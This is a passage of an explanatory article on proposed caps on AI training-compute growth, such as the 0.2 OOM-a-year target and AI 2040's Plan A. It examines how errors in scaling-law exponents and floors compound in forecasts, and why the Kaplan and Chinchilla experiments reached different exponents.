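# Uncertainty in scaling-law forecasts and what it means for caps on training compute growth

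## Compute growth caps and the forecasts they depend on

Companies that build large AI models have improved them largely by training each generation with more computation than the last. Some people worried about the pace of this progress have proposed a compute growth cap, which would limit how much the largest allowed training run may grow in a year. The cap is meant to limit how fast AI systems gain abilities, so whoever sets it needs to forecast how much more capable a model becomes with each permitted increase. That forecast usually comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Researchers have fitted several, and the formulas disagree, in some cases about the same runs.

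### Training compute and its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

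Because the amounts of training compute are enormous, researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth measured in OOM adds up from year to year. At 0.2 OOM a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, so it increases tenfold (1 OOM) in five years and a hundredfold (2 OOM) in ten.

The research group Epoch AI keeps the most widely used records. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and amounts to roughly a 10,000-fold increase over the period. Epoch AI's longer series, which starts in 2010 and includes models of all kinds, shows 4.4-fold growth a year. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* found four- to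 fivefold growth after checking several ways of choosing which models to count. The largest run in these records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

This growth might slow even without a cap. About a third of the scaling since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that runs will reach nine months around 2027 and that longer ones won't make economic sense. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI examined power, chip supply, data and communication delays, and judged runs of 2×10^29 FLOP feasible by the end of the decade.

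### Loss, the floor and two exponents

A language model first learns by pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average error at this task on text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%.

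Loss falls as training compute rises, and over wide ranges the fall follows a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The general form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss that a run of that size reaches. E is the floor, or irreducible loss. No model can predict text perfectly, and E is the formula's estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers can't measure E directly, so they fit it along with A and α. A sets the scale of the part of the loss that compute can remove, and the loss exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. Multiplying compute by s multiplies the loss above the floor by s^(−α), so halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or 1,024 times if α is 0.1. Some researchers leave E out, so the whole loss follows a power law and plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes.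 With a floor, the line flattens as compute grows.

The allocation exponent, a, describes how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable weights) times the number of tokens it trains on. The best model size grows as C^a, and the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a). If compute rises a hundredfold and a is 0.5, the developer should make the model ten times larger and use ten times the text. If a is 0.7, the model should be about 25 times larger, with only four times the text. The two best-known sets of experiments, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and by the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model, gave different values for this exponent. A cap depends more directly on α than on a, but the two are connected, because a run that divides its compute badly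 ends with a higher loss than necessary, and a law fitted to such runs reflects that extra loss.

### The 0.2 OOM target

No government appears to have adopted a compute growth cap. Governments that have regulated training compute have used thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set one at 10^26 FLOP (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). A threshold triggers duties such as reporting and safety evaluations for any model above it, but it does not forbid the model or limit the size of later ones.

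The idea exists as a proposal, and the plainest version is a post on the forum LessWrong from March 2023. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, urged humanity to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 to 2050, a figure that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested. In year Y, every run would have to stay below

10^(24 + 0.2(Y − 2022)) FLOP

which gives 10^24 in 2022, 6.3×10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. The limit grows by 58% a year and doubles every 18 months. Nardo put the actual trend at 0.5 OOM a year. On Epoch AI's figures of four- to fivefold it is 0.6 to 0.7, so the target would cut the growth rate, counted in OOM, by about two thirds. The gap in levels is by now very large. Grok 4 is some 80 times over the limit for 2026 and would have had to wait until the middle of 2035. The 2×10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is 5,000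 times that year's limit.

Nardo modelled the target on the 2°C goal of the Paris climate agreement and did not specify how to enforce it or why to adopt it, so that people with different policies and reasons could support the same number. Nardo estimated the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the post, at 2.8×10^25 FLOP. The formula does not allow a training run of that size until March 2029, and Nardo called the target an "effective moratorium" on anything larger until then. Existing systems would keep spreading through the economy in the meantime, and Nardo argued that little would be lost because an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

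Commenters objected to the cap's starting point more than to its growth rate. One wrote that a cap set below an existing model would ask everyone who had not built a GPT-4 to accept second-class status until 2029, so it was much less likely to be adopted than a cap set at the current frontier. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. A baseline fixed on the day of the negotiation would also reward anyone who wanted a looser limit for delaying the talks, and the 1 January 2022 baseline was meant to remove that incentive. The commenter answered that the nuclear powers could threaten others with embargo or invasion, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. This seems right as far as it goes. Nardo's defence, that the post offered a target and left enforcement to others, does not address whether anyone would sign.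 Another commenter questioned the growth rate, asking why a safety limit should include a fixed yearly increase when climate targets include no scheduled warming.

Another worry was compute overhang, the stock of chips that builds up when the permitted runs grow more slowly than the supply of hardware. The larger the stock, the further ahead a defector could jump. Nardo's defenders pointed out that 0.2 OOM a year is faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. That comparison makes the target look more generous than it is. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023, so a limit rising by 0.2 would let spending on the largest run grow by only about 6% a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 0.40 OOM a year. If sales kept that pace, the overhang would widen every year under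 the target.

### What Plan A caps

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a more recent and far more detailed proposal that is easy to mistake for a growth cap of the same type. It is a scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, a course the team calls Plan A. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes nations "capping growth at one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade", which looks at first like a cap of 0.3 OOM a year on compute.

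Kokotajlo explains in the interview that the doubling refers to the economy. Once AI systems can do most human work, growth in the scenario becomes so fast that governments, fearing its destabilising effects, limit it to about one doubling a year. They do this with tradable permits for compute and robots, and Kokotajlo says that this is not one of the plan's core principles. The limit on compute itself is much looser. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the passage in which the countries hold their total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year, with a US allowance in 2032 equivalent to five billion Nvidia H100 chips. These limits apply to a country's total production, not to the size of a single training run.

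Davidson (2026) argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if the Plan A deal broke down, the compute built up under it would feed an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI systems automate AI research. As Davidson describes it, the deal pauses progress in software and lets capabilities rise through hardware. In a supplement to the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. The scenario's team had estimated that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster, so the hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times faster. One reader objected that some experiments take a week however many chips are available. The team is also quite uncertain about the size of this effect. In a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, it guesses that ten times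 less compute would slow an explosion sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Over a hundredfold change, the ends of that interval compound to 12 and 64.

### From permitted step to capability

A cap in Nardo's style relies on a chain of inference. The regulator allows training compute to grow to a certain multiple of last year's. A scaling law converts this permitted step into a predicted fall in loss, and some further relation converts the fall in loss into predicted new abilities. Each conversion has its own uncertainty, and the step itself is also uncertain.

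A cap of 0.2 OOM a year could permit fast progress or force training runs to shrink, depending on how training compute is counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act adds the compute used for later stages such as fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The article also cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, or 0.4 OOM a year. If that rate held under the cap, effective compute would still grow by 0.6 OOM, or fourfold, every year. (It might not hold, since algorithmic research itself uses a lot of compute.) To account for this, Nardo suggested an "effective training footprint", which multiplies a model's compute by the gain from any major algorithmic innovation behind it. Applied to all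 algorithmic progress at the nine-month rate, however, that adjustment would require the actual size of the largest run to shrink by 37% a year.

The conversion from step to loss depends on α. With illustrative values of the exponent, one year's growth removes the following share of the loss above the floor:

| Growth in compute over the year | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM (the target) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
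| 0.7 OOM (the recent trend) | 7.7% | 15% | 21% |

In every column, progress under the target is about three tenths of what the trend would bring. A regulator can therefore estimate with some confidence how much a cap slows the fall in loss relative to the trend, even without knowing α. The amount of progress that continues under the cap is less certain, because it varies threefold across the table and because the floor, which determines how much loss remains to remove, is also uncertain. The formula also assumes that developers can find enough text to use each step well. Researchers cited in the article expect language models to exhaust the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

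The conversion from loss to capability is the least regular. Loss falls smoothly with compute, but abilities do not always improve as smoothly. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at around 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute. Critics of the idea of "emergent" abilities argue that all-or-nothing scoring produces these jumps and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right about the underlying skill, but regulators often care about the all-or-nothing outcome, such as whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

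Later stages of training can also add a lot of capability that pretraining loss does not measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. A regulator who had used the older models to forecast the gain from one permitted step would have expected less than half the gain that followed.

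## How forecast error grows with distance from the data

A cap that rises every year keeps allowing training runs larger than any before them. A regulator who uses a scaling law to forecast the results of these runs is therefore always extrapolating beyond the fitting range, the span of compute covered by the runs used to fit the law. A small error in the exponent has little effect on the forecast one annual increase past that range, but a much larger effect ten increases past it. The effect is larger still when the regulator uses the law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss.

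### A small error in the exponent

Suppose the regulator knows the floor E exactly and has a reliable measurement of the loss at some amount of compute. Call the loss above the floor at that point R₀. At m times the compute, the power law gives a loss above the floor of

R = R₀·m^(−α)

A regulator who mistakenly uses α + δ will forecast R₀·m^(−α−δ). Dividing the true value by the forecast cancels both R₀ and α, which leaves

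true value / forecast = m^δ

The relative error depends only on δ and the distance m. Its logarithm is δ·ln m, so each additional order of magnitude of distance adds the same amount to the log error.

An error of 0.02 in the exponent is quite realistic. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a range of 0.155 to 0.178 for the Chinchilla experiments alone. With δ = 0.02, the error grows like this:

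| Compute relative to the starting point | Error in the loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| 1.58× (one year at 0.2 OOM) | 0.9% |
| 4× | 2.8% |
| 100× | 9.6% |
| 10,000× | 20% |

If the regulator's exponent is too high, the real model has a higher loss than forecast. An exponent that is too low is the more worrying mistake for someone setting a cap, because the real model then has a lower loss than the regulator planned for.

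These errors are best measured against the part of the loss above the floor, rather than the total loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets the exponent at 1/6 and fits the best Chinchilla run at each of seven compute budgets, with a floor of 1.76. Its formula gives a loss of about 1.93 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is only 0.17 above the floor. A 10% error in that 0.17 is under 1% of the total loss, but the 0.17 is all that later runs can remove under this formula.

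### The prediction interval

Statisticians have a standard way to put a margin on this kind of forecast. Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line,

ln(L − E) = ln A − α·ln C

so with x for ln C and y for ln(L − E), fitting the law means drawing a line through the observed runs. Its slope is −α. For a new run at x, Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, gives the prediction interval as

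ŷ ± t·√( MSE·( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ) )

Here ŷ is the height of the fitted line at x, n is the number of observed runs, x̄ is their average log compute, and MSE (mean square error) measures how widely the runs scatter around the line. The multiplier t is a little over 2 for a 95% interval with ten or more runs. Inside the inner bracket, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run itself, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the new run's compute.

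A least-squares line always passes through the average point of the data. An error in the slope tilts the line around that point, so the forecast moves by the slope error times the distance from that point. This is the δ·ln m of the derivation above, with the distance measured from the centre of the data. A regulator who measures from the largest run will understate the error. If the runs are spread evenly over three OOM, the largest is 1.5 OOM from the centre.

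For ten runs spaced evenly over three OOM of compute, with 1% scatter in the loss above the floor, the 95% interval is ±2.4% at the centre, ±2.7% at the largest run, ±3.6% at 100 times the largest run's compute and ±4.8% at 10,000 times. These errors are small, but the same calculation puts the exponent within ±0.003, while the Chinchilla range above is 0.023 wide. Most of the disagreement between published exponents must therefore come from something the formula leaves out.

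Penn State restricts the formula to values of x inside the range of the data, but anyone setting a cap is always asking about values outside it. The lesson's example, which predicts skin cancer deaths in US states from latitude, shows why the widening is easy to miss in other fields. Moving from the average latitude, near 40 degrees, to 28 degrees almost triples the margin of error on the average death rate. The interval for a single state grows by only about 6%, because individual states already scatter so widely around the fitted line. Training runs scatter far less, so uncertainty in the slope dominates the interval sooner.

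More runs narrow the interval, but a wider range of compute narrows it faster. Spreading the same ten runs over four orders of magnitude would cut the slope error by a quarter. The regulator would need about 20 runs to get that improvement within three orders of magnitude.

### How much compute reaches a given loss

A regulator worried about some level of capability will often want to know how much compute it takes to get there. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, invert the power law to answer this. Reaching a loss that is R above the floor takes

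C = (A/R)^(1/α)

which is why halving R takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The exponent now sits in the denominator of another exponent, and small changes in it have large effects:

| Loss exponent α | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | Years at 0.2 OOM a year | Years at 0.7 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 207× | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 102× | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.17 | 59× | 8.9 | 2.5 |

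When a forecast extrapolates to about 100× beyond the data, an error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the forecast loss by 10%. The same error changes the estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The curve of loss against compute is nearly flat, so a small vertical shift in the curve greatly changes the compute at which it reaches that loss.

To halve the loss above the floor, compute must grow by a factor whose logarithm is ln 2/α. An error of δ in α changes that logarithm by roughly δ·ln 2/α², which is large because α is small. If α were 0.5, the same range of ±0.02 would change the required compute by about 12% from end to end, compared with a factor of 3.5 in the table.

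The error looks milder when measured in years, because the limit grows exponentially. If a regulator believes α is 0.13 when it is actually 0.17, models will reach the target loss 2.7 years earlier than expected under the 0.2 OOM cap, or about nine months earlier on the recent trend. The slower cap also leaves the regulator more years to notice the mistake.

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows the floor. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) also lets the floor vary and looks for near-optimal fits, which are different parameter choices that match the observed runs almost equally well. In synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error gave estimates of the compute needed to reach one loss that differed by a factor of 74.6, at around 300 times the largest run. In four real sets of training runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146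 among fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard method's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest attainable. But the synthetic case shows that the problem remains even when the fit is nearly perfect, because a higher floor with a steeper exponent can match the observed runs almost as well as a lower floor with a shallower one.

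### Parameters, formula and regime

A forecast can go wrong because the fitted parameters are off, the formula has the wrong shape, or the world changes after the fit. Reported intervals mostly reflect uncertainty in the parameters. Scaling-law studies have often reported no interval at all. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes earlier extrapolation studies for giving only single estimates and calls relying on them "too risky" for expensive decisions.

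Parameter error is the easiest of these to reduce, because it shrinks as runs accumulate. In *Prediction Intervals*, a review of forecasting practice, Chatfield (1998) judges that parameter error is usually smaller than the error from choosing the wrong model, except when records are short (fewer than about 50 observations) and horizons are long. Scaling-law fits often have short records and always have long horizons, so the exception often applies.

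The choice of formula matters more, and the floor shows why. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies that fit a power law without a floor get a loss exponent near 0.05, while Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.15 describes only the part of the loss above a floor. Near the data the two descriptions can agree quite well. To see how they part, match them at 10^21 FLOP, using the *Neural Scaling Universality* formula for the version with a floor:

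| Compute relative to 10^21 FLOP | Loss, with a floor of 1.76 | Loss, no floor, exponent 0.05 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 4× | 2.19 | 2.15 | 0.04 |
| 100× | 2.01 | 1.83 | 0.18 |
| 10,000× | 1.88 | 1.45 | 0.42 |

At 10,000×, a δ of 0.02 produces an error of roughly 0.02 in loss, and the gap between the two formulas is about 18 times as large. The curve without a floor drops below the other formula's minimum loss by around 200×.

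Much smaller changes to the formula matter too. *Neural Scaling Universality* fits the Chinchilla runs twice, once with width and depth as separate variables and once with only the parameter count. The first fit gives a loss floor of 1.785 ± 0.006 and the second 1.762 ± 0.003. The gap between them is more than twice the two margins combined, so neither margin reflects the uncertainty from the choice of formula. For a regulator asking when models will reach a loss of 1.85, switching between these floors with everything else fixed changes the answer about sixfold.

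A formula's good fit to the data is weak evidence that it will hold beyond that data. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the Chinchilla formula described all of its original runs well, including those that used the most compute. When they fitted it only to the runs that used little compute and forecast runs with 50 times as much, its accuracy fell, and it fell further as they widened the gap. They note that the formula has no term for the noise that comes from training on small batches of text.

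Oil price forecasts had the same problem. Chatfield describes how the statistician Draper compared forecasts of the 1990 oil price from ten models built on data up to 1980. The forecasts differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty within the selected model, normally the only part analysts report, made up just 20% or so of the total.

A change of regime can also cause forecast error, even when the formula fits past data perfectly. A power law describes a model family trained in a certain way, and Zhao and Ren point out that a new training method or data mix can change both the floor and the slope.

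OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, written for the evaluation organisation METR) fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. The series plots loss against release date, not compute, so it does not show that the exponent on compute changed. Bigger runs, better algorithms and better data could each have contributed, and a growth cap limits only the first. Still, anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 line through 2026 would have missed badly.

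Breaks on this scale may be uncommon. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They found clear breaks in some trends but concluded that these were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

Methods for computing a forecast interval differ in how much of the forecast error they capture. The bootstrap refits the formula many times to resampled data and reports the spread of the results. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that this interval is too narrow because it measures the spread of the fit and leaves out the scatter of a new run around it. The paper recommends conformal prediction instead, in which researchers fit the formula, forecast a set of runs that the fit did not use, sort the errors, and put the middle 90% of those errors around the new forecast. This method assumes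 that the new run is similar in kind to the held-out runs, so the held-out runs have to lie in the direction of the extrapolation.

| Method | Parameters | Choice of formula | Change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval for a fitted line | Yes, with the floor held fixed | No | No |
| Bootstrap | Yes, without the scatter of a new run | No | No |
| Range of all near-optimal fits | Yes, including the floor | No | No |
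| Conformal interval from larger held-out runs | Yes | Only at distances already tested | No |

In ordinary forecasting, leaving out sources of uncertainty makes prediction intervals too narrow. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman on R-bloggers, reports that 95% intervals from a common family of forecasting models contained the actual outcome only 71% to 87% of the time on held-out data.

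### Errors that add up and errors that partly cancel

Under a cap, the regulator forecasts one permitted step after another, and some errors accumulate faster than others over those steps. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. It changes by an average amount μ each year, plus a random shock that stays in the level afterwards. If a forecaster estimates the drift as μ̂, the error after τ years is

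τ·(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

where each n is one year's shock. An error in the drift repeats every year in the same direction, so its total grows in proportion to τ. Independent shocks partly cancel, and their typical total grows only as √τ.

The loss above the floor fits this framework if the annual step is constant. The drift is −α times the logarithm of the step, so a wrong exponent is a wrong drift. The table takes a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, δ = 0.02, and an illustrative shock of 2% a year in the loss above the floor:

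| Years | Error from the wrong exponent | Typical error from independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.4% |
| 30 | 32% | 12% |

For the first few years, chance variation contributes more to forecast error than uncertainty in the scaling exponent does. After about five years the exponent contributes more, and by the end of a 30-year target like Nardo's it accounts for most of the error.

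The error from shocks grows with the length of the forecast only if the shocks persist. A better optimiser carries over to every later model, so its effect stays in the level. A bug that spoils one training run has little effect on the next, so scatter of that sort is no larger after 20 years than after one. Good years can also cluster, as Farmer and Lafond found in their cost data. In their model, clustering can raise the error from shocks by up to about 40%, but that error still grows as the square root of time.

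In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. For a forecast τ years ahead based on w past yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/w. The first term comes from shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift, and they are equal when τ = w. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach by making forecasts from past dates, including more than 8,000 based on five-year records, and the growth in error closely matched the prediction. They forecast costs, not training losses, but the same arithmetic applies. A regulator with five years of comparable frontier runs should trust the slope for about five years.

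### What refitting repairs

Forecasters can limit this error by measuring each year's largest run, refitting the law and forecasting only the next step. The forecast then starts from the latest measured loss, which already includes the effects of all past shocks, and reaches only one step ahead, so a δ of 0.02 puts it off by 0.9% each time. The new run also lies at the far end of the data, where it most reduces uncertainty about the slope. In the example of ten runs over three OOM, one more run 0.2 OOM beyond the largest would cut the slope's margin by about 12%.

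But a regulator can restart the forecast from the latest run every year and still use the wrong exponent. Each forecast is then off by less than 1%, well inside the 2% of ordinary yearly variation, so it looks accurate. Because the errors are all in the same direction, they add up over ten years to the same 9.6% as before, and total progress under the cap drifts away from what the regulator meant to allow.

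The drift is hard to detect from frontier runs alone. With independent shocks of 2% a year, the average yearly surprise would take about 19 years to reach two standard errors from zero, and by then the total error would be 19%. At the recent growth rate of 0.7 OOM a year, it would take about two years, because larger yearly steps in compute give more information about the slope. A tight cap therefore slows learning about the exponent it depends on, unless the regulator also collects data from well-controlled smaller runs over a wide range of compute.

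Refitting does little to correct a wrong formula. It adjusts the parameters so that the curve passes near the newest point, but the curve beyond that point is as doubtful as before.

It also adapts slowly when the trend changes. Suppose a regulator estimates the yearly fall in loss from the last five yearly changes, the window Farmer and Lafond mostly used, and the true pace jumps sevenfold. After one year the estimate is only 2.2 times the old pace, and it takes five years to reach the new one. A shorter window would adapt faster, but its estimates would be noisier in years when the pace has not changed.

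Every version of this remedy is limited because the regulator learns how far a permitted step went only after a developer has trained the model. If the model's loss is well below the forecast, refitting the scaling law can justify a smaller step next year, but the more capable model will already exist.

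## Why two sets of training experiments gave different exponents

The best-known scaling laws come from training experiments at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022. OpenAI's results implied that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model, while DeepMind's implied that the developer should enlarge the model and the training text in equal proportion. For about two years developers tended to follow OpenAI's advice and built models that were too large for the text they trained on. Researchers did not work out why the experiments disagreed until 2024. The causes they found mostly affect the smallest and cheapest runs, which is a problem for regulators because those are the runs they could afford.

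### OpenAI's experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, on about 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Most runs used a batch size (the number of tokens a model processes before each update to its weights) of 524,288 and the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 updates, a stage called warmup, and then fell gradually to zero over a run of 250,000 updates.

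To find the best model size for a given compute budget, the team compared the training curves of all the models and picked the one with the lowest loss at that budget. One long run therefore gave a data point for every smaller budget. But the model picked for a small budget was often near the start of a schedule meant for a run many times longer.

With no correction, the best model size in these experiments grows as C^0.88, a figure that Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took from one of the 2020 plots. Kaplan and colleagues did not recommend it, because they knew that their batch was too large for small models. Beyond a critical batch size, B_crit, extra tokens in each update add little. The team measured B_crit, found that it rises as the loss falls, and estimated how much compute each run would have needed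 with a small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

With Kaplan and colleagues' fitted values, the correction divides compute by about 14 at a loss of 6 but by only 1.5 at a loss of 3. This stretches the lower end of the compute axis, so the same range of model sizes covers a wider span of compute. The model-size exponent therefore drops to 0.73, and the loss exponent falls from 0.057 to 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected trend for predictions, and later researchers usually quote it.

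### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, counting embeddings, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and estimated the allocation exponent in three ways.

One method resembled OpenAI's. It took the lowest loss at each budget, but from four separate run lengths for every model size, and gave an exponent of 0.50. Another fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. It gave 0.49. The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

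L = E + G/N^p + H/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor, which came out at 1.69. G/N^p is the loss that comes from having a finite model, and H/D^q is the loss that comes from having finite text. (The paper writes α and β for the exponents called p and q here.) Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a larger model means less text. The loss is lowest where p times the model term equals q times the text term, and solving for N gives

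N ∝ C^(q/(p+q)) and L − E ∝ C^(−pq/(p+q))

The fitted values, p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, make the allocation exponent 0.46 and the loss exponent 0.155. (A refit of the same runs by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, raised the loss exponent to 0.178, and the next section looks at how precisely the data fix these numbers.)

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
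|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion, without embeddings | 70 million to 16 billion, with embeddings |
| Span of compute | About 8 OOM | 2.7 OOM, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, in the nine-budget method |
| Learning-rate schedule | The same for most runs | Matched to each run |
| Allocation exponent | 0.73 (0.88 uncorrected) | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Loss exponent | 0.050 (0.057 uncorrected), no floor | 0.155, above a floor of 1.69 |

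The allocation exponents lead to very different recommendations at large scale. If compute grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.5 implies a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text. An exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 830 times larger, trained on only 12 times as much text. The uncorrected exponent of 0.88 implies a model about 3,300 times larger, trained on three times as much text.

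Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of text. In a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the best size according to their method, and a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the best size according to OpenAI's law. The smaller model again reached a lower loss.

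These tests show that following OpenAI's law led to models that were too large. They are weaker evidence for the exact exponent, since Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable runs at large scale, with no runs in between. The exponent may also change with scale. When Hoffmann and colleagues split their data into thirds by compute budget and fitted each separately, they got different lines, which suggested that even smaller models might be best at very large budgets.

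### What distorted the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule contributed to the difference. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so OpenAI's method would make short runs look worse than they are and underestimate the value of moderate amounts of text. They also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

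In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation, mostly through algebra. Embeddings grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the network grows much faster. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller and less compute-intensive than they are.

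As a hypothetical example, suppose the best model size grows 100-fold while compute grows 10,000-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses nine tenths of the smallest model, size appears to grow 1,000-fold and compute 100,000-fold, so the exponent appears to be 0.6. Small models also look more efficient than they are at small compute budgets, which steepens the trend further.

Pearce and Song used DeepMind's fitted formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, and counted parameters and compute as OpenAI had. This gave an allocation exponent of 0.74, or 0.78 with the constants from the refit. They then trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them. Switching to DeepMind's approach to the learning-rate schedule raised the exponent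 from 0.46 to 0.49, a small change in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected.

Porian and colleagues tested more causes with far more compute. They ran over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They first copied OpenAI's main settings and then corrected them one at a time:

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
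|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

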